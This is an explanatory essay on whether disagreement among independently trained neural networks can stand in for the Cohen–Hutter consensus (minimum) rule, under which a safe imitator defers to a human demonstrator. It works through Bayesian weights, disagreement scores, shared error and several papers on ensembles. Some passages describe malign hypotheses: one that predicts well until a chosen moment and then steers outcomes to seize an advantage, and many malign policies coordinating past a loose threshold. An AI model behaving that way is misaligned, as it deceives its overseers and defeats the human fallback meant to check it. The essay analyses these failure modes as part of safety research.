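# Can disagreement among independently trained neural networks stand in for consensus among hypotheses?

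## What does a consensus scheme need, and why use an ensemble to supply it?

In machine learning, a consensus scheme is a method for cautious prediction and action. The system keeps many hypotheses about the process it is trying to predict, and it acts only as far as every sufficiently plausible hypothesis supports the action. When the hypotheses conflict, the system abstains and hands the case to a fallback, usually a human. The designers don't need to know which hypothesis is correct. As long as the correct one is among those the system consults, it is enough to block a bad action, even if all the others support that action.

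Nobody can compute that set of hypotheses for a modern neural network. A common suggestion is to train several networks separately on the same task, compare their answers, and abstain when they disagree. Such a group is called a *deep ensemble*, and each network in it is a *member*. Ensembles are easy to build, and their members do disagree. It is much less clear whether they disagree on the inputs where the scheme should abstain, and that depends on what the scheme uses its hypotheses for.

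### Hypotheses and their weights

A hypothesis here is anything that assigns probabilities to what happens next. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, its *prior weight*, before seeing any data. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives the *posterior weights*. If two hypotheses start with equal weights, and one gives probability 0.9 to each event that occurs while the other gives 0.5, their weights are 0.64 and 0.36 after one event and 0.997 and 0.003 after ten.

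This arithmetic can't separate two hypotheses that have given the same probabilities to everything so far, because their weights keep the ratio they started with. Usually that is harmless, but safety researchers worry about the *malign hypothesis*, one that predicts well until a chosen moment and then errs on purpose to influence the world. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in the comments on michaelcohen's Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). His hypothesis simulates an alien civilisation whose inhabitants realise that they are inside a simulation. They predict well so that the learner keeps their hypothesis, and eventually they use its predictions to seize an advantage. Until then it predicts as well as the true hypothesis, so the learner can't use past data to rule it out.

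### The minimum rule

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, worked out a consensus scheme that limits what such a hypothesis can do. (Michael Cohen, the first author, is the michaelcohen of the forum post, which announced the result.) Their learner is an imitator: it tries to act as a demonstrator, typically a person, would act. Each hypothesis is a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to every available action in light of everything that has happened so far. The environment never resets, so a single mistake may be permanent, but at any step the imitator can ask the demonstrator to choose instead. One step goes like this:

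1. Compute each policy's posterior weight from its prior weight and the probabilities it gave to the demonstrator's past choices. The imitator's own choices don't count as evidence.
2. Rank the policies by posterior weight. Keep a policy if its weight is at least α times the sum of its own weight and the weights of all policies ranked above it. The designer sets α, and a smaller α keeps more policies.
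3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept policy gives it.
4. These minimums usually sum to less than one. With the leftover probability, query the demonstrator.

In symbols, with $K$ for the set of kept policies, the imitator takes action $a$ by itself with probability $\min_{\pi \in K} \pi(a)$, and it queries with probability

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi \in K} \pi(a).$$

Take four policies, two actions and α = 0.05:

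| Policy | Posterior weight | Weight as a share of its own and all heavier | Probability of *a* | Probability of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Policy 4 falls below the threshold and drops out. Among the other three, the lowest probability for *a* is 0.3 and the lowest for *b* is 0.1, so the imitator takes *a* with probability 0.3, *b* with probability 0.1, and queries with probability 0.6. An ordinary Bayesian average over all four policies would take *a* about 81 percent of the time and never query. Without policy 3, which carries only 9 percent of the weight, the imitator's query probability would fall to 0.1.

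A forerunner of the minimum appears in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an agent that maximises its worst-case reward over a set of world-models. The agent can defer to a mentor when this pessimism makes it too cautious to explore.

Cohen and colleagues ran their rule on a toy problem. A travel agent sends restaurant preferences for three fussy clients, and a client quits once the recommendations clearly stop matching that client's tastes. The imitator chooses among about half a million policies, with α set to $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 timesteps, it queried 487 times on average, and no client quit. Clients make requests in only three-eighths of the timesteps, so it queried on roughly 4 percent of requests. At timestep 1,000 of one run, the probability of a particular recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across the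 kept policies, and the imitator used 0.11.

### What the guarantee assumes

If the demonstrator's true policy is among those kept, the imitator acting alone can never give an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Malign policies in the kept set can do little more than provoke queries. If we include the demonstrator's choices when queried, an action can become more likely than under the demonstrator alone, but at most twice as likely at any one step. Cohen and colleagues also prove that queries become rare over time, and that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge.

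The guarantee assumes that the true policy is in the kept set. It also assumes that the fallback is safe.

To keep the true policy, the hypotheses must include it, a condition known as *realizability*, and α must be small compared with its prior weight $w$. The chance that the true policy stays in the kept set forever is then at least $1 - \alpha/w$, so an α of one thousandth of $w$ gives at least 99.9 percent. Koen Holtman, commenting on michaelcohen's post, showed what happens when α is too large. Imagine ten billion policies with equal weight, all but one of them malign, that all behave like the demonstrator until the same moment. With α at one in ten thousand, the rule keeps only ten thousand policies, almost certainly without the true one, and the malign policies can act together unopposed. An α below one in ten billion keeps every policy and blocks the attack.

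Smaller values of α lead to more queries, and the proven limit on querying grows with the inverse cube of α. The designer also has to guess $w$ to set α, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to do this. They also concede that realizability is infeasible in many real settings, since any computational model of a person will be somewhat inaccurate.

The fallback looks unproblematic in imitation learning, where the demonstrator's behaviour is the standard of safety, but elsewhere its safety is a substantive assumption. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of safe learning, sketched a related algorithm under michaelcohen's post and assumed that replacing a prediction with a query never makes safe behaviour unsafe, but added that this assumption "can and should be questioned". Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, asked in reply what would happen if many well-behaved systems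 all stopped to defer at the same time.

### Chance and missing knowledge

The minimum rule treats aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty very differently. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even when the true process is known. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and the right information would remove it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, gives a test: someone who knew the exact probability of every outcome would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if several outcomes remained possible.

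Suppose two kept policies both assign probability 0.5 to the demonstrator choosing *a* and 0.5 to *b*. The minimums are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to one, so the imitator never queries. If instead one policy assigns probability one to *a* and the other assigns probability one to *b*, both minimums are zero and the imitator always queries. An equal-weight average of the two policies gives 50–50 in both cases, but the second is the only one where querying would teach the imitator anything about how the demonstrator chooses. A consensus scheme therefore needs the separate hypotheses and can't work from their average.

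*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows with a small example that epistemic uncertainty can remain however much training data a learner gets, so the common definition of it as whatever more training data would remove can't be right. In the example, the input is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance. At input 0 the label is a coin toss unrelated to the hidden bit, and at input 1 the label equals the hidden bit. All the training data come from input 0, so even a billion examples would not help a learner predict the label at input 1, although a single observation there would settle it. It is therefore more useful to ask which data would help. A query helps because it gets the demonstrator's answer at the input where the hypotheses conflict.

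Usage isn't settled beyond that. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a dispute about the error that arises when a class of models is too limited to represent the truth. Some researchers count this error as aleatoric because more data can't remove it within that class, while others don't because a better class would remove it. For a consensus scheme, the label matters less than the risk that all the hypotheses agree on a wrong answer because none of them can express the right one.

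### From the posterior to an ensemble

A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights (unrelated to posterior weights), and a large network has billions of them. Every setting of those numbers is a hypothesis. Ranking all the settings by posterior probability is infeasible. Ordinary training instead produces one network by gradient descent, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on the training data.

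Repeating the training with a different *seed*, which changes the random starting weights and the order of the data, gives another network that fits about equally well. Engineers had long combined such networks to improve accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using them to measure uncertainty, compared the results with approximate Bayesian methods, and showed that the approach scaled to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper presented the approach as an alternative to Bayesian methods, but *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* argues that it can be read as one of them. Bayesian prediction averages over hypotheses in proportion to their posterior weight. A handful of draws from the posterior can approximate that average, and the members of an ensemble might serve as those draws.

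Even if seeds did sample a posterior, a minimum depends more than an average on including every hypothesis. Omitting a hypothesis with 1 percent of the weight moves an average prediction by at most one percentage point, but omitting it from a minimum can change the probability of a query from 1 to 0. In the worked example, the decisive policy had 9 percent of the weight, and five perfect draws from the posterior would miss it 62 percent of the time. With α at $10^{-14}$, as in the travel-agent problem, the kept set can include policies with so little weight that no feasible number of draws would find them. So an ensemble can approximate Bayesian averaging decently and still approximate consensus poorly.

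Menda and co-workers tried this substitution in a 2019 experiment, cited by Cohen and colleagues, in which an imitator deferred to the demonstrator whenever an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough. Deferring made the imitator more robust, but the environment restarted after failures, so a missed warning did little harm.

### The 2021 exchange

Commenters on michaelcohen's post briefly argued about whether the substitution could carry the guarantee over to deep learning. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher posting as evhub, liked the Bayesian scheme because it "only acts on consensus" and the true hypothesis always counts toward that consensus. But Hubinger pointed out that gradient descent offers nothing comparable. At best, it resembles picking the single most probable hypothesis under some preference for simple ones, and it seemed very hard to Hubinger to get from there to the several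 most probable hypotheses the scheme requires.

Kosoy was more hopeful, suggesting that if gradient descent finds the most probable hypothesis, then running it from random initial conditions, or adding gradually shrinking noise to the search, might give "something like top N posterior models". Kosoy had already proposed checking how well a population of networks agree, while granting that this would have no formal guarantees.

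Hubinger replied that there was strong evidence against it: models from the same basic training process "are likely to be highly correlated" in their behaviour. Hubinger tied this to *variance*, the part of a predictor's error that changes from one training run to the next. Variance seemed to be low in very large networks, and Hubinger expected it to fall further as they grew. Kosoy added the reference to a reading list, and that part of the discussion ended. Elsewhere in the thread, Vlad Mikulik raised a similar worry about correlated errors. Cohen agreed that an ensemble of neural networks might have them, and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

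Hubinger's reply is a good objection, but correlated behaviour alone doesn't defeat the proposal. Competent networks should agree on most inputs because they are right most of the time. The problem is *joint failure*, when all ensemble members are wrong in the same way on an input. How often that happens is an empirical question, and nobody in the thread gave a numerical estimate.

### What the members would have to do

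More recent work applies consensus to a plain list of models, with no posterior over them, which makes it easier to say what an ensemble must supply. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts with *k* models, of which one hopes that *s* are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all *k* probabilities. It abstains after *R* rejected candidates. The chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average chance for the *s* safest models.

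When *s* and *R* are both 1, this is the minimum rule again, so each output appears with the lowest probability any model gives it, and the remaining probability goes to abstention. The three kept policies in the worked example would produce the same probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.

The guarantee applies to each prompt separately, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it fails on any prompt where every model is unsafe. For an ensemble, including the right hypothesis therefore means only that, on each input where a bad action is possible, at least one member gives that action a low probability. This can be a different member on different inputs. Suppose the demonstrator would take an action *a* 1 percent of the time, and three members give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.85. The minimum rule takes *a* with probability 0.85 and queries with probability 0.05. Almost all of the members'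 error is *shared error*, the part common to all of them, which causes no disagreement.

The members must also disagree where they would be wrong, and preferably not elsewhere. If they often differ on inputs they handle well, the user has to raise the level of disagreement at which the ensemble abstains, or the human will get too many queries. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in what they would write. The Bayesian imitator can reduce this kind of disagreement because every answer from the demonstrator lowers the weight of the policies that predicted badly, whereas the members of an ensemble go on disagreeing until someone retrains them.

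They must also keep doing this under *distribution shift*, when inputs in use differ from those in training. An imitator causes some of that shift itself, because its actions affect which inputs it gets next. On familiar inputs, the training data push the members towards the right answer. On unfamiliar ones, their answers depend largely on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Members that differ only in seed have the same training method, so they share this bias. Young argues that ensemble disagreement reflects the training procedure more than missing knowledge. The hidden-bit construction illustrates the danger, because its training data contain nothing about input 1. If the shared bias leads every member to answer 1 there, the ensemble is unanimous but wrong half the time.

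## What does disagreement measure, and what can it not see?

A unanimous ensemble has zero disagreement whether it is right or wrong. When the members differ, the measured disagreement depends on how the designer scores it, and the usual scores behave quite differently from the minimum rule.

### Three scores

Suppose an ensemble has $S$ members, and member $s$ gives probability $q_s$ to the answer "yes" on a yes-or-no question. Write $\bar q$ for the average of these probabilities. The simplest score is the *variance* of the predictions, their average squared distance from the mean:

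$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_s (q_s-\bar q)^2.$$

The *mutual-information* score uses entropy, a measure of how unsure a single prediction is:

$$H(q) = -q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

Entropy is zero when $q$ is 0 or 1, and it peaks at about 0.69 when $q$ is 0.5. (The unit is the *nat*, which goes with natural logarithms.) The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

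$$H(\bar q)-\frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(q_s).$$

Disagreement can be scored as the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. For a yes-or-no question, this score is zero when every member gives a probability of 0.5, and 0.69 nats when half give 0 and half give 1, although the average prediction is 0.5 in both cases. Researchers commonly read the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the difference as epistemic uncertainty. They also use the score to choose which examples a person should label next, under the name BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement).

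The third score, the *spread*, is the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble's combined prediction, so it measures how much loss combining the members removes. Loss here usually means *log loss*, $-\ln$ of the probability given to the actual outcome.

None of these scores is right for every purpose. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the loss the user cares about, so variance goes with squared error and entropy with log loss. A consensus scheme instead checks whether any plausible hypothesis counts against an action.

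### One dissenter

If four members of a five-member ensemble give "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the fifth gives it 0.05, their average is 0.77. The entropy of that average is 0.54 nats and each member's entropy is 0.20, so the mutual information is 0.34. Under the minimum rule, "yes" gets 0.05 from the fifth member and "no" gets 0.05 from the other four, and the ensemble abstains with the remaining probability of 0.90.

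The table compares this ensemble with two larger ones. Its spread column combines the members by geometric pooling, a method explained below.

| Members | Average | Variance | Mutual information | Spread | Probability of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at 0.95, 1 at 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.130 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 99 at 0.95, 1 at 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.90 |
| 50 at 0.65, 50 at 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.30 |

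One dissenter among the second ensemble's 100 members barely changes the first three scores. All three rank the third ensemble, which is mildly split down the middle, as more uncertain than the second. The minimum rule reverses this ranking by a wide margin. Any threshold on variance, mutual information or spread that makes the second ensemble abstain would also make the third abstain.

This is because the scores are averages. If a fraction $w$ of the members dissents and the two camps differ by $d$, the variance is $w(1-w)d^2$, which shrinks towards zero along with $w$. The minimum rule's probability of abstaining on a yes-or-no question is the highest prediction minus the lowest, which doesn't depend on $w$. (In the Bayesian scheme, a policy's weight affects only whether it passes the α threshold.) *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026)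 surveys alternatives that compare the members two at a time, but those are also averages. One such score, the expected pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.85 nats for the five-member ensemble and only 0.05 for the one with 99 members against the dissenter.

Dilution can be useful. An average tolerates a few bad members, whereas under the minimum rule one badly trained member can cause constant abstention, and adding members can never reduce it. Dilution is also mild in most ensembles used in practice. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the computation needed for training keeps most deep ensembles to between five and ten members. A lone dissenter is easy to detect at that size, though an ensemble that small may not contain one.

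Wimmer and colleagues argue that a score for epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing, and they show that mutual information isn't. A learner that finds every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible scores 0.19 nats, while one that is sure the probability is either 0 or 1, but can't tell which, scores 0.69. Members that confidently contradict each other therefore raise the score much more than members that are each vague in a different way. The minimum rule would abstain in both cases.

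A designer who dislikes these properties can apply the minimum rule directly to the members. This solves the dilution problem, but no score can help with an error that all the members share.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how disagreement relates to error when the loss is squared error. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer turns out to be "yes" and 0 if "no". Each member's error has two parts, its distance from the average prediction and the average prediction's distance from the outcome:

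$$q_s-y=(q_s-\bar q)+(\bar q-y).$$

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term disappears, because deviations from an average sum to zero, and this leaves the *ambiguity decomposition*:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s (q_s-y)^2}_{\text{average member error}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s (q_s-\bar q)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{(\bar q-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}}.$$

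The identity holds exactly for every input. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same algebra for members with unequal weights, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to teams of AI forecasters answering yes-or-no questions.

In the five-member example, if the answer is "yes", the average member error is 0.183 and the ensemble error is 0.053. If the answer is "no", they are 0.723 and 0.593. Disagreement is 0.130 in both cases because the disagreement term doesn't include the answer, $y$. We can therefore compute disagreement without knowing the answer, but we can't use it to tell a nearly correct ensemble from a badly wrong one.

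Neither term on the right can be negative, so the average member error is always at least as large as the disagreement. Members that differ widely therefore can't all be accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby used this bound to choose training data for five networks learning a simple square wave. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and asked for the correct value at the input where the networks disagreed most. The networks learned better from these examples than from randomly chosen ones.

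Low disagreement, however, does not guarantee low error, as Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out. They added that the networks in a strongly biased ensemble compute very similar functions, so they will disagree little, even on inputs outside the training set.

High disagreement can also come from the training procedure. Young proves that doubling the scale of the random starting weights quadruples the ensemble's variance when the model is linear, has more parameters than examples, and is trained by gradient descent. The variance grows even though the data, and what the model could learn from them, stay the same.

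### The same result for log loss

Log loss has a matching identity if the members' predictions are combined by *geometric pooling*: average the logarithms of their probabilities, convert back, and rescale so that the results sum to one. For an outcome $y$, the pooled probability is

$$g(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_s q_s(y)^{1/S},$$

where $q_s(y)$ is the probability member $s$ gives to $y$, and $Z$ is the total before rescaling. Taking $-\ln$ of both sides and rearranging gives

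$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_s -\ln q_s(y)\;-\;\bigl(-\ln g(y)\bigr)=-\ln Z.$$

The left side is the spread. The right side doesn't involve the outcome, so the spread is the same whatever happens. It is zero when the members agree exactly and positive otherwise. In the five-member example, $Z$ is 0.617, so the spread is 0.48 nats. Averaging the probabilities directly would give a spread of 0.38 if the answer is "yes" and 0.94 if it is "no".

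Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove results of this kind for a broad range of losses. They also show that the pattern fails when the loss only counts right and wrong answers, because the effect of disagreement then depends on the true label. Suppose the five members vote, four for "yes" and one for "no". If the answer is "yes", the average member error rate is 20 percent and the majority makes no error, so the disagreement helps. If the answer is "no", the average is 80 percent and the majority is wrong, so the same disagreement hurts.

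Some loss is unavoidable because outcomes are partly random. The rest is *reducible loss*, which a predictor that knew the true probabilities would not incur. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, subtract the unavoidable part from both sides and average over inputs:

$$\text{average member's reducible loss}=\text{spread}+\text{ensemble's reducible loss}.$$

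They call the first term on the right visible and the second invisible. Both shrink as models grow, but at different rates. The invisible term is the shared error, which we can now define exactly as the reducible loss that remains after combining the members' predictions. For squared error, if the true probability of "yes" is $p$, the shared error is $(\bar q-p)^2$, and chance adds $p(1-p)$ to the ensemble's expected error.

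Measures of disagreement use only the differences between members, so they cannot capture an error that all the members share. Such an error is most likely to be hidden in the average member entropy, a term in the mutual-information formula. This term is usually read as aleatoric uncertainty, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that it includes any ignorance the members have in common.

Shared error is a little broader than joint failure. In the five-member example, if the answer is "no", the combined prediction is badly wrong and the shared error is large, but the one good member still makes the minimum rule abstain.

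### Agreement that is right, random or wrong

When all the members give the same prediction, variance, mutual information, spread and the probability of abstaining are all zero. The members may agree because they are right, because the outcome is random and their prediction correctly reflects that, or because they are all wrong. The table shows the first two cases and two versions of the third, with entropy and losses in nats.

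| Case | Every member gives "yes" | True probability of "yes" | Members' entropy | Unavoidable loss | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and are right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Agree that the outcome is random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Agree and are confidently wrong | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.65 |
| Agree on 50–50 but the answer is fixed | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

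The ensemble's output is identical when its members are right and when they are confidently wrong. It is also identical for a coin toss and for a fixed answer that no member knows, though the high entropy of a 50–50 prediction would at least make a cautious user hesitate.

Ordinary training can produce the last of these cases. Young tested this with a noisier version of the hidden-bit problem, in which the label at input 1 matches the hidden bit 90 percent of the time. In an ensemble that sampled the possibilities faithfully, half the members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1. Its mutual information would be 0.368 nats, and the minimum rule would abstain with probability 0.8. But a network that can't know the bit gets the lowest expected log loss by predicting 0.5, so successful training pushes every member towards 0.5. In ensembles of eight small networks, mutual information fell from 0.231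 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. A calibration check would not catch this, because across many hidden bits, events given a 50 percent chance do happen half the time.

The same confusion arises when networks predict a quantity along with its noise level. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly in one region, where the data have almost no noise. Regularisation, the part of training that discourages complicated solutions, made the networks' curves too smooth there. The networks all fitted roughly the same wrong curve, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low, and they predicted too much noise to account for their errors. A reader of the two estimates would wrongly conclude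 that the data in that region were noisy and that the ensemble had fitted the curve well.

Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. For a deep ensemble, this check requires information beyond the members' predictions. Held-out data can reveal errors the members share on inputs like those in training, but the hidden-bit problem has no held-out examples at input 1. Even one outcome there may not show whether the members are wrong. If they all predict 0.5, the log loss is 0.69 whether the label comes from a coin toss or is always 1. Distinguishing these cases would take repeated outcomes at that input, but an ensemble whose members all agree never queries the demonstrator to get them.

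## Does training from new seeds sample the hypotheses that matter?

An ensemble queries the demonstrator only if its members disagree, and whether they disagree depends on which hypotheses training finds. On the optimistic view, each new seed draws a hypothesis at random from the Bayesian posterior, so a large enough ensemble would contain every plausible hypothesis that predicts a different action.

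### The case that members are posterior samples

Yoshua Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposed an AI that keeps track of all the plausible hypotheses and rejects an action if any of them predicts major harm. In a comment on the proposal, ryan_greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that doing this with proper Bayesian methods would improve much on an ordinary ensemble. If the prior is the distribution of random starting weights, and the posterior is the part of that distribution that performs well on the training data, then on this view training N networks from different starting weights is a very good approximation to drawing N samples from the posterior.

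Sampling that posterior literally would mean drawing random weights and keeping the network only if it already fits the data, which would almost never happen with a large network. Training instead adjusts every draw until it fits. The argument holds only if these adjusted networks behave like the very rare ones that would have fitted from the start. ryan_greenblatt thought that most theories of how networks learn predict this, but offered no measurement.

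*Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* compares ensembles with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow method for sampling a network's posterior that researchers use as the reference for faster ones. On a small curve-fitting task, adding networks to an ensemble, up to 50, brought it closer to the reference of 5,000 samples. A popular fast approximation that samples around a single solution gained very little from extra samples. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the ensemble's predictions again matched the reference much better than the approximation's did.

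Both comparisons test the Bayesian average, not consensus.

 

The same essay argues that the members need not be posterior samples. A designer who can choose only a handful of networks would rather avoid exact samples, because some would be redundant and others would come from regions of low probability. This advice is sensible for approximating an average, but not for the minimum rule.

### An exact result, with a convenient prior

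Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further and prove that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging. The proof depends on letting the data choose the prior, a practice known as *empirical Bayes*. It goes like this:

1. Among all possible priors, look for one that gives the training data the highest probability. Any such prior puts all its weight on the network settings that fit the data best.
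2. Suppose each of the M members has reached the best possible fit. A prior that gives each member weight 1/M, and everything else zero, is then among the winners.
3. All the members give the data the same probability, so Bayes's rule leaves their weights at 1/M. The posterior equals the prior, and averaging the members' predictions is exact Bayesian prediction.

This argument is correct, but it gives almost no support to a consensus scheme, because it works just as well for M identical copies of one network, which would never disagree. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are equally optimal and that their theorem doesn't identify which of them gives the best uncertainty estimates. They also acknowledge that such priors may be too strong, since the posterior is the same as the prior.

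The bigger problem is that every hypothesis outside the ensemble has a prior weight of zero. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee depends on the true policy's prior weight, so it is empty if training didn't find that policy.

### What the 0.95 correlation measures

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend ensembles without choosing a prior. They start from the *bootstrap*, which refits a model many times, each time with new random weights on the training examples. The variation among the refitted models indicates how much the result depends on the particular data collected. Jain and Bates prove that, as the dataset grows, the mutual-information score of the refitted models approaches that of the true Bayesian posterior.

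When the model is a neural network, each refit also has its own seed, so both the seeds and the reweighting contribute to the bootstrap score. Jain and Bates split this score exactly into a *seed part* and a *resampling part*. The seed part is the mutual-information score of an ensemble trained on one reweighted dataset, averaged over many such datasets. The resampling part is the rest of the score, which comes from the reweighting. The members of a deep ensemble all train on the original data, so their disagreement can only measure something like the seed part.

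To compare them, Jain and Bates trained an ordinary ensemble on each of four tasks, then another ensemble on each of many reweighted versions of the data. With ensembles of 25, that takes 650 networks per task. The ratios in the table are slopes of best-fit lines across test inputs.

| Task | Ensemble size | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Ensemble's score ÷ seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble's score with seed part |
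|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 25 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet photographs | 10 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions | 25 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| News topics | 25 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

So the ensemble's disagreement closely tracks the seed part, which is the larger of the two parts in every task. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles capture most of an asymptotically correct estimate of Bayesian uncertainty.

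The correlations of about 0.95 are between two measures of how much predictions vary with the seed, one on the original data and one on reweighted copies of it. They show that this variation is a stable property of an input, but not that it matches missing knowledge, because the comparison includes no independent measurement of missing knowledge.

The theorem doesn't close this gap either, because it assumes that refitting always finds the best fit, that the model can represent the true process, and that enough data would determine the model's parameters. Under those conditions, with enough data, the seed would make no difference and all of the bootstrap's variation would come from resampling. In the experiments, most of the variation comes from the seed, so the networks are far from meeting the conditions under which the theorem connects the bootstrap to the posterior. Jain and Bates themselves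 call some of these assumptions tenuous for deep networks.

They also suggest that practitioners who want to reduce their uncertainty may do better to train a bigger ensemble than to collect more data. This is reasonable if the uncertainty comes from the random seed, because averaging removes it. But training more networks on the same data adds no information about the world, so it can't reveal what the demonstrator would do on an input where that is unknown.

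### Two regions and a hidden coin

Young's hidden-bit problem violates the assumption that enough data would determine the model's parameters. In the noisy version, the two hypotheses about input 1 make identical predictions at input 0, so data from input 0 never move their weights from 50–50.

By Young's bound, ten observations at input 1 would be enough to bring the expected uncertainty below about 0.006 nats. The problem can also arise when input 1 is merely rare in the training data. If one example in a million comes from input 1, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains until the dataset has roughly 780,000 examples.

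Young proves that more data from the training region can slightly increase epistemic uncertainty outside it. In a smooth version of the problem, two hypotheses agree throughout the training region and differ beyond it. Going from 2 to 32 training examples raised the average epistemic uncertainty at a nearby outside point from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The added examples sharpen each hypothesis's prediction at that point without helping to tell the two hypotheses apart, so their predictions conflict more.

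A faithful sampler would handle the noisy hidden-bit problem well, because ten members would almost always disagree. They would all draw the same hypothesis only about 0.2 percent of the time.

### When every member learns the average

Young's Theorem 5 explains why trained networks may not behave like this. It concerns networks trained across many related problems, each with its own hidden bit. For each problem, the network receives the data, predicts the answer at input 1, and is scored by log loss. This setup describes networks that learn a task from examples in their input, without further training.

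Such training favors a prediction of 0.5, the average of the two hypotheses' predictions. That prediction has an expected log loss of 0.69 nats, compared with 1.20 for a member that follows one hypothesis and always predicts 0.9.

The theorem generalizes this. It assumes that the networks can express the hedged prediction, that this prediction alone minimizes expected loss, and that almost every seed gets close to it with enough training. All the members then converge on the same prediction, and any reasonable disagreement score goes to zero, however many members there are. The epistemic uncertainty stays the same, because it depends on the problem, not the training.

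This is why disagreement nearly vanished in Young's ensembles of eight small networks. The score was higher early in training, but it was no more useful as a warning then, because the networks had learned little and the score reflected their random starting weights.

The collapse undermines the analogy between members and hypotheses. Each fully trained member has, in effect, already averaged over the hypotheses. A consensus scheme can't use that average, because comparing eight copies of it recovers nothing about the two hypotheses that went into it. Better training makes this worse by bringing the members closer to the same averaged answer.

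Theorem 5 doesn't cover an ordinary ensemble trained once on a single dataset. If all the data come from input 0, no training example pulls the members towards 0.5 at input 1, so they could still differ there.

### When the starting weights decide

Young's Theorem 6 covers something closer to that ordinary case, though only for linear models. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and is trained on one example, with inputs (1, 0) and answer 1. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 1 but does not change $w_2$, because $x_2$ is zero in the example. At (0, 1), the trained model predicts $w_2$, which is still the random number it started with.

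If the starting weights have standard deviation σ, the ensemble's variance at (0, 1) is σ². That number is a setting in the training code. If our real uncertainty about $w_2$ has standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ², so the ensemble is off by a factor of $(\sigma/\tau)^2$. With τ at 1, a σ of 0.1 makes the reported variance a hundred times too small, and a σ of 10 makes it a hundred times too large. (Young writes α where this example has σ. It has nothing to do with the α that sets the consensus threshold.)

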